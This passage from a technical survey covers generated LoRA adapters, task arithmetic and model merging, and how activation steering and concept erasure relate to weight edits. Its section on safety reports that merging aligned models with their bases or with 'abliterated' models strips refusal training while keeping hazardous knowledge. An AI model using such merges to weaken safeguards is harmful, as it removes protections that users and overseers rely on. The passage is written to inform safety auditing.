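Training is conventional here too. Developers use gradient training on inputs and desired outputs to adjust A and B, keeping the adapter inactive for tokens before the switch. The timing is unusual because the model uses one set of weights for some tokens in a response and another set for the rest. Contrastive activation addition similarly leaves the prompt alone and steers only the tokens after it. Because the adapter was finished before the request but took effect partway through it, there is no single answer to whether someone changed "the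 model" before or during use.

### Adapters that another network produces

In all the cases so far, someone trained A and B directly. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce them instead. Before hypernetworks were used with LoRA, *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to generate an earlier kind of adapter, made of small extra layers, from a written description of a task.

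*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to LoRA. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and a separate model turns the description into a vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector, along with codes for the layer and matrix type, and outputs A and B for every matrix the adapter modifies. This takes one forward pass and needs no task examples, loss or gradient.

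The hypernetwork needs a lot of training. Charakorn and colleagues used 479 tasks, with 128 descriptions of each. For each example, the hypernetwork generates an adapter, the language model attempts the task with that adapter attached, and gradients from its errors adjust the hypernetwork. They also tried training the hypernetwork only to copy existing adapters. It reproduced them well but failed on new tasks, perhaps because adapters for similar tasks can have very different weights.

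On eight benchmarks that were not among the training tasks, average scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were:

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0 |
| Base model with three examples in the prompt | 66.5 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 |
| Adapter generated from a description | 73.9 |
| Adapter trained on each benchmark | 75.8 |

Generated adapters clearly beat prompting and came close to adapters trained for each task. But a single fixed adapter, trained once on the whole collection of tasks, achieved 11.9 of the 13.9 points that generated adapters gained over the base model. Generating the adapter from a task description added only about two points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on similar tasks, many of them multiple-choice questions like those in the benchmarks.

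A later system generates adapters from documents. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, start from a technique called context distillation. A "teacher" copy of a model answers questions with a document in its prompt, and a "student" copy without the document learns to give the same answers. The usual way to do this takes many gradient steps for each new document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a hypernetwork on a large number of documents, using the loss

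divergence between (model with the document in its prompt) and (model with the generated adapter and no document)

After this training, one pass over a new document produces an adapter that the model can use in place of the text. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a test that requires combining facts from long texts, a small Gemma model with a generated adapter reached 86% of the score it got with the text in its prompt. Generating the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary distillation on 25 practice questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75%. Distillation on the exact test question reached 90% in 40 seconds, but a real user could rarely do that.

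Charakorn and colleagues suggest safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for this treatment, since they otherwise take up space in every conversation. This is still a conjecture, because their experiments concern facts in documents. The experiment closest to a test of it had discouraging results. When they gave the hypernetwork a question instead of a document and left the document in the prompt, the model occasionally answered correctly, but its outputs were typically wordy. By word overlap, recall was 0.59 and precision only 0.04. A hypernetwork trained on instructions might do much better.

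Other groups are extending the idea. *SHINE* (2026) uses the language model itself as part of the hypernetwork. *vSFT* (2026) cites versions that turn code repositories and agents' skills into adapters, and proposes one that repeatedly updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments. It adds that an operator could store and edit such adapters as plain text and convert them to weights only when needed.

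Whether a generated adapter is "training-free" depends on what the term means. It needs no gradients at request time and no new training data for the task, but it changes the weights the model uses. It also relies on earlier gradient training, as guided decoding relies on a trained reward model. Unlike an ordinary adapter, which is trained in advance for a particular behaviour, a generated adapter comes from a general procedure that was trained to turn text into weight changes and is applied to the user's text.

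### Trained weights, selective deployment

An ordinary adapter is a product of training under any of the definitions above, because its gradient training ends before the first request arrives. This is true even if the adapter is served separately or loaded a fraction of a second before use.

The definitions are harder to apply to how an adapter is served. Skifstad and colleagues count a method as inference-time if it steers generation without changing the weights. An adapter that runs alongside W arguably qualifies, but merging the same adapter changes W and so doesn't. Both setups produce the same answers apart from rounding, so the distinction depends only on where the operator stores the numbers and doesn't help a user predict how the model will behave.

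Switching adapters per request makes a system's behavior harder to test. If a developer trains refusal into an adapter, only the requests that use the adapter get the benefit. A safety test of the base model may be a poor guide to its behavior with an adapter attached, so an auditor would need to test the combinations that users can reach and record which adapter handled each request. With full fine-tuning, the auditor could test one set of weights and know that every user received it.

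A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can undo full fine-tuning completely, so reversibility is less distinctive of LoRA than it first appears. Ostermann and colleagues nevertheless rate it as a strength of LoRA and a weakness of full fine-tuning, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) similarly classes LoRA as a modular change to a model's parameters. LoRA's advantage is that it needs much less storage. In the GPT-3 example of Hu and colleagues, each adapter took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred of them and the base model fit into about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters that small make it practical for an operator to undo the training after one request and apply different training for the next.

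## Task arithmetic and model merging: new weights without new training

Merging an adapter into its base model adds one set of trained changes to the weights. Model merging usually combines the changes from two or more models, which may change the same weight in opposite directions. The merged model runs like any other. Because merging is only arithmetic on stored numbers, it requires access to the weights but no graphics processor.

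### Adding and subtracting what training changed

Most merging methods start from the task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

τ = θ (fine-tuned) − θ0

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights in one long list, so a model with 8 billion weights has task vectors of 8 billion numbers. Task arithmetic scales these vectors and adds them to the starting model:

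θ = θ0 + Σλτ

The sum runs over all the fine-tuned models, and λ sets how much of each task vector to add.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, θ0 = (1.0, 2.0). One team fine-tunes it for mathematics and gets (1.4, 1.9), while another fine-tunes it for coding and gets (0.9, 2.6). The task vectors are:

- **Mathematics:** (0.4, −0.1)
- **Coding:** (−0.1, 0.6)

The two task vectors add up to (0.3, 0.5). With λ = 0.5 for both, the merged model is (1.0, 2.0) + (0.15, 0.25) = (1.15, 2.25). This is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models, because the λ values add up to 1. With λ = 1 for both, the result would be (1.3, 2.5), which is no longer an average.

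Subtracting a task vector, called negation, is meant to remove a behaviour. If the second team had trained its model on insults, a developer could compute θ0 − 0.5τ = (1.05, 1.7) and hope for a model that is less insulting than the base. The reasoning is the same as for a steering vector with a negative strength, but the subtraction happens in the weights. Developers can also add a task vector to a different model. Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that when a developer releases an updated base model, adding the old version's instruction-tuning vector to it could avoid the need to repeat the instruction tuning.

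A task vector works only over a limited range of scales. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) took the vector from the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-12B to its instruction-tuned version, multiplied it by a factor λ, and added it to the pretrained weights. With λ = 1, which gives the instruction-tuned model, the model scored 77% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. The score fell to 59% with λ = 1.5 and to 10% with λ = 2.

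Plain averaging is older than task arithmetic. Researchers were averaging checkpoints from a single training run by 2018, and "model soups", which average several fine-tuned versions of one model, followed in 2022. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used averaging to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that can follow alignment training. They split about 326,000 instruction examples at random into four parts, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B on each part, and averaged the four copies. Each copy should learn to follow instructions in general but also pick up quirks from its own part of the data, and averaging should keep the shared skill while weakening the quirks. The averaged model scored 0.6 to 3.3 points higher than a model fine-tuned on all the data at once on each of the nine benchmarks in their main comparison.

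### Why a shared starting point helps

Averaging the weights of two working models can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, a tiny network might add the outputs of two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 1 and −1, an input of 3 gives 3 + 0 and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3, so the network computes the absolute value. A second network with weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function with its units in the opposite order. But averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

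Large networks have the same symmetry on a much bigger scale. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a network with *m* hidden layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)^*m* equivalent orderings of its units. Two models trained separately from scratch generally end up with different orderings, so averaging their weights combines unrelated units. Fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model mostly avoids this, because each unit tends to keep the role it acquired in pretraining.

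Researchers describe models that they can safely average as having linear mode connectivity. The definition considers every model on the straight line between two trained ones:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2, for α between 0 and 1

The two models are linearly mode connected if the loss along this line never rises much above the loss at the worse end. The height of any rise between the ends is called the barrier. In the absolute-value example, both ends have zero error and the midpoint is useless, so the barrier is high.

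Song and Zheng also give a limit on how bad the halfway model can be:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (C/8) × (distance between the models)²

C measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance cuts the maximum damage to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from the pretrained model, so two fine-tuned versions are usually close to each other too. The formula limits the damage from merging but doesn't guarantee that the merged model will be better than either parent.

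### Resolving conflicts between models

The mathematics and coding vectors in the example disagree about both weights. Task arithmetic lets the opposing changes partly cancel, while TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to prevent this. For each weight, it adds up the changes, takes the sign of the total as the agreed direction, discards any change with the other sign and averages what is left:

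- **First weight:** 0.4 and −0.1 add up to 0.3, so the agreed direction is up. TIES discards −0.1 and keeps 0.4.
- **Second weight:** −0.1 and 0.6 add up to 0.5, so the agreed direction is again up. TIES discards −0.1 and keeps 0.6.

The merged task vector is (0.4, 0.6), and λ = 0.5 gives a model of (1.2, 2.3), compared with (1.15, 2.25) before. Both weights are now further from the base model. (The full method also has a trimming step at the start, which sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.)

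Whether merging helps depends on the models. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested it on the kind of models that people publish. They took two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion, and collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each from Hugging Face, a public repository. The versions had little in common. Those of the smaller Llama included a mathematics model, a coding model and one that evaluates offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

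The researchers merged random subsets of between two and ten versions, and then all 12, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tried Model Stock, which pulls the average back towards the base model when the versions differ a lot. They also tried TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which break each layer's changes down into their main directions and rebalance these. With all 12 versions, the average changes from the base model were:

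| Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| One fine-tuned version, no merging | −1.1 |
| Task arithmetic | +1.0 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.1 |
| Model Stock | +0.1 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.4 |
| Iso-C | −5.4 |

A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, is an add-on to the others. It made little difference to task arithmetic's score when 12 versions were merged.

Task arithmetic was the only basic method that improved reliably as more models were merged. It beat the base model in 49% of merges of two fine-tuned versions, 88% of merges of four, and every merge of six or more. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their base model on their own, so the gains from merging didn't come only from a few good versions.

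Hitit and colleagues attribute the result to cancellation. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, as one might expect of models trained for unrelated purposes. The average of 12 mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each of them (1/√12). By default, the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so the winning "task arithmetic" was in effect a plain average and stayed close to the base model. When the researchers turned off this division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

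TIES removes much of the cancellation that kept the average safe. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ increased, so the researchers ran it at λ = 0.1, compared with 1.0 for task arithmetic. At that setting, TIES hardly changed the model. They chose these settings using the same benchmarks they report. The study is therefore good evidence that small steps are safer when models have little in common, but weaker evidence that resolving conflicts is a bad idea. In a side experiment with three mathematics models and three medical ones, merging all six with task arithmetic or TIES worked about as well as merging each group separately.

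The paper also claims that task arithmetic beat the best single version for three of the four base models. This claim is harder to trust because, in the supporting table, 75% of the individual versions of Qwen3-4B score higher than the supposed best one.

The choice of method seems to matter less in larger merges. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from bases with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They had up to nine specialists for each base, in fields such as algebra, code and biology. For a given base, the average loss after merging *k* specialists closely followed

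loss = floor + A/(*k* + *b*)

where the floor, A and *b* are constants fitted to the results. If *b* is close to zero, five specialists remove 80% of the loss above the floor that a single specialist would have, and nine remove 89%. Larger bases had lower floors, and the gaps between plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and a fourth method shrank as the models and the number of specialists grew. Wang and colleagues trained most of these specialists themselves with identical settings, which makes for tidier merges than a collection of strangers' models.

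### When a merge collapses

Merging can fail even when the models share a starting point. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist that both came from Qwen2.5-7B. The base model averaged 68.0 on six benchmarks. After the researchers scaled the two task vectors to the same length, adding half of their average to the base model lowered the score to 49.5, and adding all of it lowered the score to 28.8. TIES did better than plain task arithmetic at the half setting, scoring 61.1, but that was still below the base model.

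Lee and colleagues examined 22 merges across four model families. Fifteen stayed within a point of the base model or improved on it, seven collapsed, and none fell in between. They used the variance of the task vectors, which measures how much the specialists' changes differ, to predict which merges would collapse. For the first weight in the example, the changes of 0.4 and −0.1 have an average square of 0.085, while the square of their average is 0.0225. The variance is the difference, 0.0625, which is the part of the average square that is lost when the changes are averaged.

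Their score combines this variance with the number of models and the size of the step. It flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges. They also made 14 predictions before evaluating the merges, and 12 were right. Measures of how often the specialists' signs conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, were misleading, because harmless merges tended to have more conflicts.

A plausible reason is that the size of the changes matters more than their direction. When the researchers trained two smaller specialists, one on Japanese web text and the other on medical abstracts, the score rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training. They then continued training at a higher learning rate. Each specialist kept improving in its own field, but the merged model collapsed, as expected from the score. This fits the formula for the halfway model, in which the possible damage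 grows with the square of the distance.

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair, PRISM, which averages the task vectors and keeps only the changes that stand out from the disagreement between them. It brought the merged mathematics and coding model's score back to 67.8. But PRISM's update was only 2.2% as large as the plain average, and the whole average scored 68.1 when shrunk to that size. On general benchmarks, then, PRISM helped mostly by making the update smaller. However, it beat both the base model and the shrunken average on four coding tests, so it seems to have kept some of the coding specialist's skill.

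### Merging an aligned model with its base

Developers can also merge an aligned model with the pretrained model it came from. Hu and colleagues did this to recover calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They measured expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

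Instruction tuning made calibration much worse in every model they tested. On a set of very hard science questions, the average confidence of Gemma-3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%. Accuracy for the 12-billion-weight version stayed at about 34%. The researchers therefore computed

θ = (1 − λ) × pretrained weights + λ × instruction-tuned weights

for values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. For their main results they followed an arc between the two models instead of this straight line, but the line gave nearly the same scores. The table shows Gemma-3-12B, with accuracy and calibration error on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Toxicity safety comes from a separate test called ToxiGen, on which higher scores are safer.

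| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Toxicity safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The halfway model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues present merges like this as improving on the aligned model in both respects, which is true on this exam. But the halfway model loses 30 points on IFEval, so it would be a much worse assistant. At λ = 0.9, Gemma keeps nearly all its ability to follow instructions, and its calibration error falls by about a fifth. This does not carry over to every model. The same setting cut Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 73.0 to 39.2.

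### What happens to safety training

In Gemma, merging reduced safety much more than instruction following. The merge at λ = 0.9, which mixes in a tenth of the base model, kept 98% of the IFEval gain from instruction tuning but only 35% of the gain in the toxicity score, where higher is safer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same merge removed the whole safety gain, lowering the toxicity score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the pretrained model's 60.3. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks could easily miss this loss.

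Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model was less safe than the public base model, but in their results all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model. Differences that small may be noise. The base model is also a low standard if the merge will replace the aligned model in a product.

These merges diluted the safety training but kept the models' dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, both models' merges scored about the same as the pretrained version or up to 2.6 points higher.

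Merging strangers' models also risks weakening refusals. All four collections in the study by Hitit and colleagues included at least one version labelled "abliterated", a common name for models whose makers have removed most of their tendency to refuse. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusal, so a merge could have become more willing to help with a crime without its score changing. Merging can also make models more resistant to jailbreaks, as it did in 2024 work that Hitit and colleagues cite. Lee and colleagues warn that their test for collapse doesn't measure safety, and that merged models need a separate safety evaluation. An auditor can't replace that evaluation with an average of the parents' results, as the Gemma figures show.

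### Letting the user choose the mixture

In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed "rewarded soups", a form of merging aimed directly at alignment. It addresses the problem that people want different things from a model. One user may care mostly about thorough answers and another about short ones, so a developer who trains on a single reward has to pick a compromise for everybody.

With rewarded soups, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a starting model on each reward. A user then states how much each reward matters, and the operator averages the copies' parameters in those proportions. Hu and colleagues interpolate between a pretrained model and its aligned version, whereas rewarded soups interpolate between models that have all had alignment training.

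Suppose that the model (1.4, 1.9) came from a reward for thoroughness and (0.9, 2.6) from a reward for brevity. Two users could then get:

- **75% thorough, 25% brief:** 0.75 × (1.4, 1.9) + 0.25 × (0.9, 2.6) = (1.275, 2.075)
- **25% thorough, 75% brief:** 0.25 × (1.4, 1.9) + 0.75 × (0.9, 2.6) = (1.025, 2.425)

With three rewards and preferences in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible mixtures, but the developer needs only three training runs. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, because every mixture of two models lies on the line between them. Even when this condition holds, the percentages describe the weights, not the behaviour. Gemma kept very different shares of its instruction following and its safety at the same λ, so a user who asks for 75% thoroughness may get much more or less.

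Rewarded soups also complicate the question of when merging applies. Merging normally happens before anyone uses the model, but here the operator can set the mixture after a user has stated a preference, perhaps moments before the first answer. Mixing the models' logits would also allow this and would leave every model's weights alone. A rewarded soup instead produces a new set of weights, which stays in place for as long as the operator keeps it. Serving many users with different preferences then runs into the same batching problem as serving many merged adapters. If each reward has its own adapter, the operator can avoid this by keeping the adapters separate and scaling each one's contribution for each request:

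W*x* + 0.75 × (thorough adapter's output) + 0.25 × (brief adapter's output)

On the rest of the four questions, a rewarded soup is like any other merge in that it makes a lasting change to the weights by arithmetic. None of the merge steps above uses gradients, although some variants learn the values of λ or merge repeatedly during a training run. The merge often needs no data either, since averaging and PRISM use only the weights, but choosing a good λ usually means testing several merges on examples. Merging can therefore be called "training-free" in the sense that it has no gradient step, even though it changes the weights. The models being merged were still trained with gradients, often by people who never planned for them to be combined.

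## When a change to activations is also a change to weights or a form of training

People usually distinguish steering from training because steering leaves the weights unchanged. But for the simplest kind of steering, whether the weights change depends only on where the operator stores the vector.

### A constant vector is a bias

Most of a model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input *x* by a matrix W and may then add a fixed vector *b*, called the bias. If an operator adds a steering vector to the output, the result is

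W*x* + *b* + αv = W*x* + (*b* + αv)

Storing *b* + αv as the layer's new bias would give the same output as adding αv to the layer's output. Suppose the weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), *b* is zero and the input is (0.5, 1), so the layer outputs (2, 1). Steering with αv = (3, 0) changes this to (5, 1), and so does a bias of (3, 0).

This also works for the residual stream, which has no weights of its own. In most designs, each layer adds the output of its feed-forward step directly to the stream, so a bias of αv on the last matrix of that step adds αv to the stream at every position. Llama models have no biases, so a developer would have to add one.

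Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as one formula:

output = (W + *m*₁ΔW)*x* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ set the strength of each change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the three methods compare as follows at a strength of 1:

| Method | What it adds to the output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole matrix and bias | ΔW*x* + Δ*b* | 16,781,312 |
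| LoRA of rank 16 | BA*x* | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | Δ*b* | 4,096 |

Any constant vector can become a bias, but no single vector can exactly reproduce an adapter, because an adapter adds something different for each input.

Xu and colleagues also compared the three forms in experiments, at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured preference, or how much more probable the model finds an answer that shows a concept than one that shows its opposite. They also measured utility, the combined probability of the two answers, as a sign that the model is still on task. With all three forms, preference rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. These results are weaker evidence of equivalence than the algebra, because almost any edit does more damage as it gets larger, and two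 methods could follow the same curve while producing quite different answers.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Some edits remove a direction instead of adding one. In concept erasure, a developer tries to delete information about one feature, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible average squared change. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the feature with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same prediction. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the feature.

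For a feature with two values, the formula reduces to

new *h* = *h* − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary, separately and together. A contrastive steering vector is also a difference between two averages, so LEACE in effect subtracts a steering vector from each activation, scaled by the right amount for that activation.

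In this invented example, two activations come from texts without the feature and two from texts with it:

| Feature | Activation | After LEACE | After plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Absent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Present | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Present | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The group averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so δ is (2, 0). Plain projection removes that direction by setting the first number to zero. Because the two numbers tend to rise together, LEACE replaces the first with a copy of the second. Both edits make the groups identical, but the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for plain projection.

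In this example, LEACE amounts to multiplying by a matrix P with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). If the activations come from the linear layer above, the developer can compute PW in advance and store it in place of W. PW also has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). For the input (0.5, 1), W gives (2, 1), which LEACE changes to (1, 1), and PW gives (1, 1) directly. When the average activation isn't zero, the formula also includes a constant, which can go into the bias.

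Steering and LEACE both use averages, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves a closer link. Steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE, for activations that have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. LEACE is then the same as plain projection.

This kind of erasure is limited, wherever the developer stores it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a feature with two values, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance, LEACE removes at most one direction, so a non-linear classifier may still find the feature. Even a linear score can sometimes rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

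### Where the identity fails

An edit to activations can be built into the weights if it applies one fixed multiplication and addition at every position, even when the resulting change depends on the input. For example, LEACE can be built into the weights although it subtracts a different amount from each activation.

Contrastive activation addition is not equivalent to adding a bias, because a bias would also act on the user's prompt, which this method leaves unchanged. The difference can matter a lot. Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty steering was much weaker when they didn't apply it to the prompt.

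An edit that depends on a threshold also can't be made just by changing existing weights. *MidSteer* includes an edit that switches a concept to its opposite, which could go into the weights because the same formula applies to every activation. The steer-to-mirror method, however, reflects an activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary, which no single matrix can do. An engineer could add a small non-linear module to check the boundary, but that would add a new part to the model rather than only change its existing weights.

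The location of an edit can also prevent it from being folded into a layer's weights. If a developer erases a direction from the residual stream after one layer, the edit applies to everything that earlier layers have written there. The stream carries those contributions forward without multiplying them by any weights, so no matrix in that layer can absorb the edit. The developer could instead remove the direction from the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, but this would also change what the earlier layers read.

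*Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into weights without trying to keep the function the same. It gives each chosen component of the model an edit of the form

ΔW = λ*uk*ᵀ

This adds the direction *u* in proportion to how well the input matches another direction *k*, and λ sets the strength. The edit therefore affects some inputs more than others, whereas the original vector was the same for every input. *Steer2Edit* calls the method training-free because all three parts come from formulas rather than gradient training, but the method still changes the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) offers a theory that covers both kinds of edit and describes steering vectors as a midpoint between temporary prompts and permanent weights.

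### Turning an adapter into a steering vector

Conversely, a developer might want to replace a trained adapter with a vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do this in *First-Order Steering* because merging combines several behaviours better than existing steering methods do. They start with one adapter per behaviour and give each a strength *s*. They then calculate how quickly the activations at a chosen layer change as *s* rises from zero, and use that rate of change as the steering vector.

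Suppose an invented two-layer model computes *x*(2 + *s*)(1 + *s*), where *s* is the strength of an adapter that acts on both layers. For *x* = 1, this is 2 + 3*s* + *s*². The slope at *s* = 0 is 3, so first-order steering adds 3*s* and ignores *s*²:

| Strength | With the adapter | With first-order steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |

Kunda and colleagues prove a bound on this error:

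error ≤ ½ × greatest curvature × (size of *s*)²

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. In the example it is 2, so the bound is *s*², which is exactly the error. For a real model, the bound adds up the curvature of every number in the activation.

A second error arises because the slope depends on the prompt. For *x* = 3, the slope in the example is 9. Kunda and colleagues want one vector for all prompts, so they average the slopes, but the average, 6, is wrong for both inputs. They show that the average squared error from this step is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs to the layer and Q is the fastest rate at which the slope changes with the input. In the example, the bound is about 18 and the actual error is 9. Both bounds concern activations, so they don't directly guarantee that the model will behave as it would with the adapter.

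To reduce these errors, Kunda and colleagues introduce HeRD-Merging. Ordinary task arithmetic adds up the adapters. HeRD-Merging adds a correction that grows with the product of the strengths, so with two adapters the update is

*s*₁ΔW₁ + *s*₂ΔW₂ + η*s*₁*s*₂R

When either adapter's strength is zero, the correction is also zero and the other adapter is unchanged. Kunda and colleagues train the low-rank matrix R for 100 gradient steps to make the merged model's next-token probabilities match a mixture calculated from the separate adapters. They then fix R and choose η with an optimiser that penalises curvature, variation between prompts and large corrections. The optimiser uses estimates because calculating the full curvature would take too much computation.

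They tested the method on three styles of writing: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 rewrote about 10,000 conversations in each style, and these served to train the adapters. The researchers then tried all eight combinations of the three styles on 100 new prompts, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer had the requested style. The percentages that did, averaged over the styles, were:

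| Model | Merged weights | First-order steering, all layers | First-order steering, one layer | Best other steering method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4 | 81.2 | 64.7 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9 | 35.4 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

Across the three models, one-layer steering with HeRD-Merging averaged 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best other method. Most of the difference comes from Qwen.

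The second and third columns are a better test of equivalence because both use adapters at every layer. Steering kept 88% of the merged model's score on Qwen but only 45% on Mistral and 50% on Gemma. On Mistral, the analogy score fell from 76.0% to 0.3%. Perhaps a fixed vector can push a model towards archaic words more easily than it can supply an analogy that suits the question, although steering mostly preserved the analogies on Qwen. The approximation is sound for small changes, but these adapters were apparently too strong for it on Mistral and Gemma.

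First-order steering also shows that a method can use derivatives without being gradient training. It uses them to measure how activations respond to an adapter, with no loss to reduce. But the adapters come from gradient training, so the steering vector carries over what the model learned from it.

### Activation changes that come from gradient training

Other methods train the activation change directly. Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, freezes the language model and learns a small function that edits its activations. The main version is

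new *h* = *h* + Rᵀ(A*h* + *c* − R*h*)

R computes a few numbers from the activation, A*h* + *c* gives their target values, and Rᵀ converts the difference into a change to the activation. Gradient training adjusts R, A and *c* to make the desired answers more probable, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose R selects the first of an activation's two numbers, and the trained edit sets that number to 1 plus half the second. The activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2.5, 3), the same result as adding a steering vector of (2, 0). But (0.5, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), whereas adding the same vector would give (2.5, 1).

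ReFT applies this edit at chosen layers and only to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt. The added computation therefore doesn't grow with prompt length, but the edit can't be merged into the weights. A simpler version closely resembles LoRA applied to the activations at certain positions. Both versions train 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

ReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can be classed as an inference-time method, but it is also fine-tuning, as its name suggests, because it learns its edits by gradient training. The training probably matters more for predicting what could go wrong. An edit trained on examples can pick up the mistakes and quirks in those examples, just as an adapter can, even if the language model is frozen.

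In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) train a similar edit after every layer of the model, where it can affect the whole residual stream. In one Llama model, the feed-forward step accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a layer's output, so an edit to that step alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes. Across four models and six tests, their method came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. LoRA scored higher on all six tests with Qwen 3 4B, although they say their method consistently beats it.

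The same kind of edit also works with reinforcement learning. Adila and colleagues used it to train a small reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model's score rose from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

These results show that training activations can be about as effective as training weights, but the two don't always produce the same functions. Take a layer that outputs *x* + F(*x*), where F keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It turns 2 into 4 and −2 into −2. Suppose a developer wants 4 and −4:

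- Fine-tuning that only rescales F can't change the output for −2, because F(−2) is zero.
- Steering that rescales the whole output can double −2 to −4, but then 4 becomes 8.
- Doing both works: setting F's contribution to zero and doubling the output gives 4 and −4.

Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that fine-tuning changes only the matrix that follows F. Full fine-tuning can change F and every other layer, so the proof doesn't show that steering can do things that training in general cannot. In this proof, "steering" means a trained matrix, not a constant vector.

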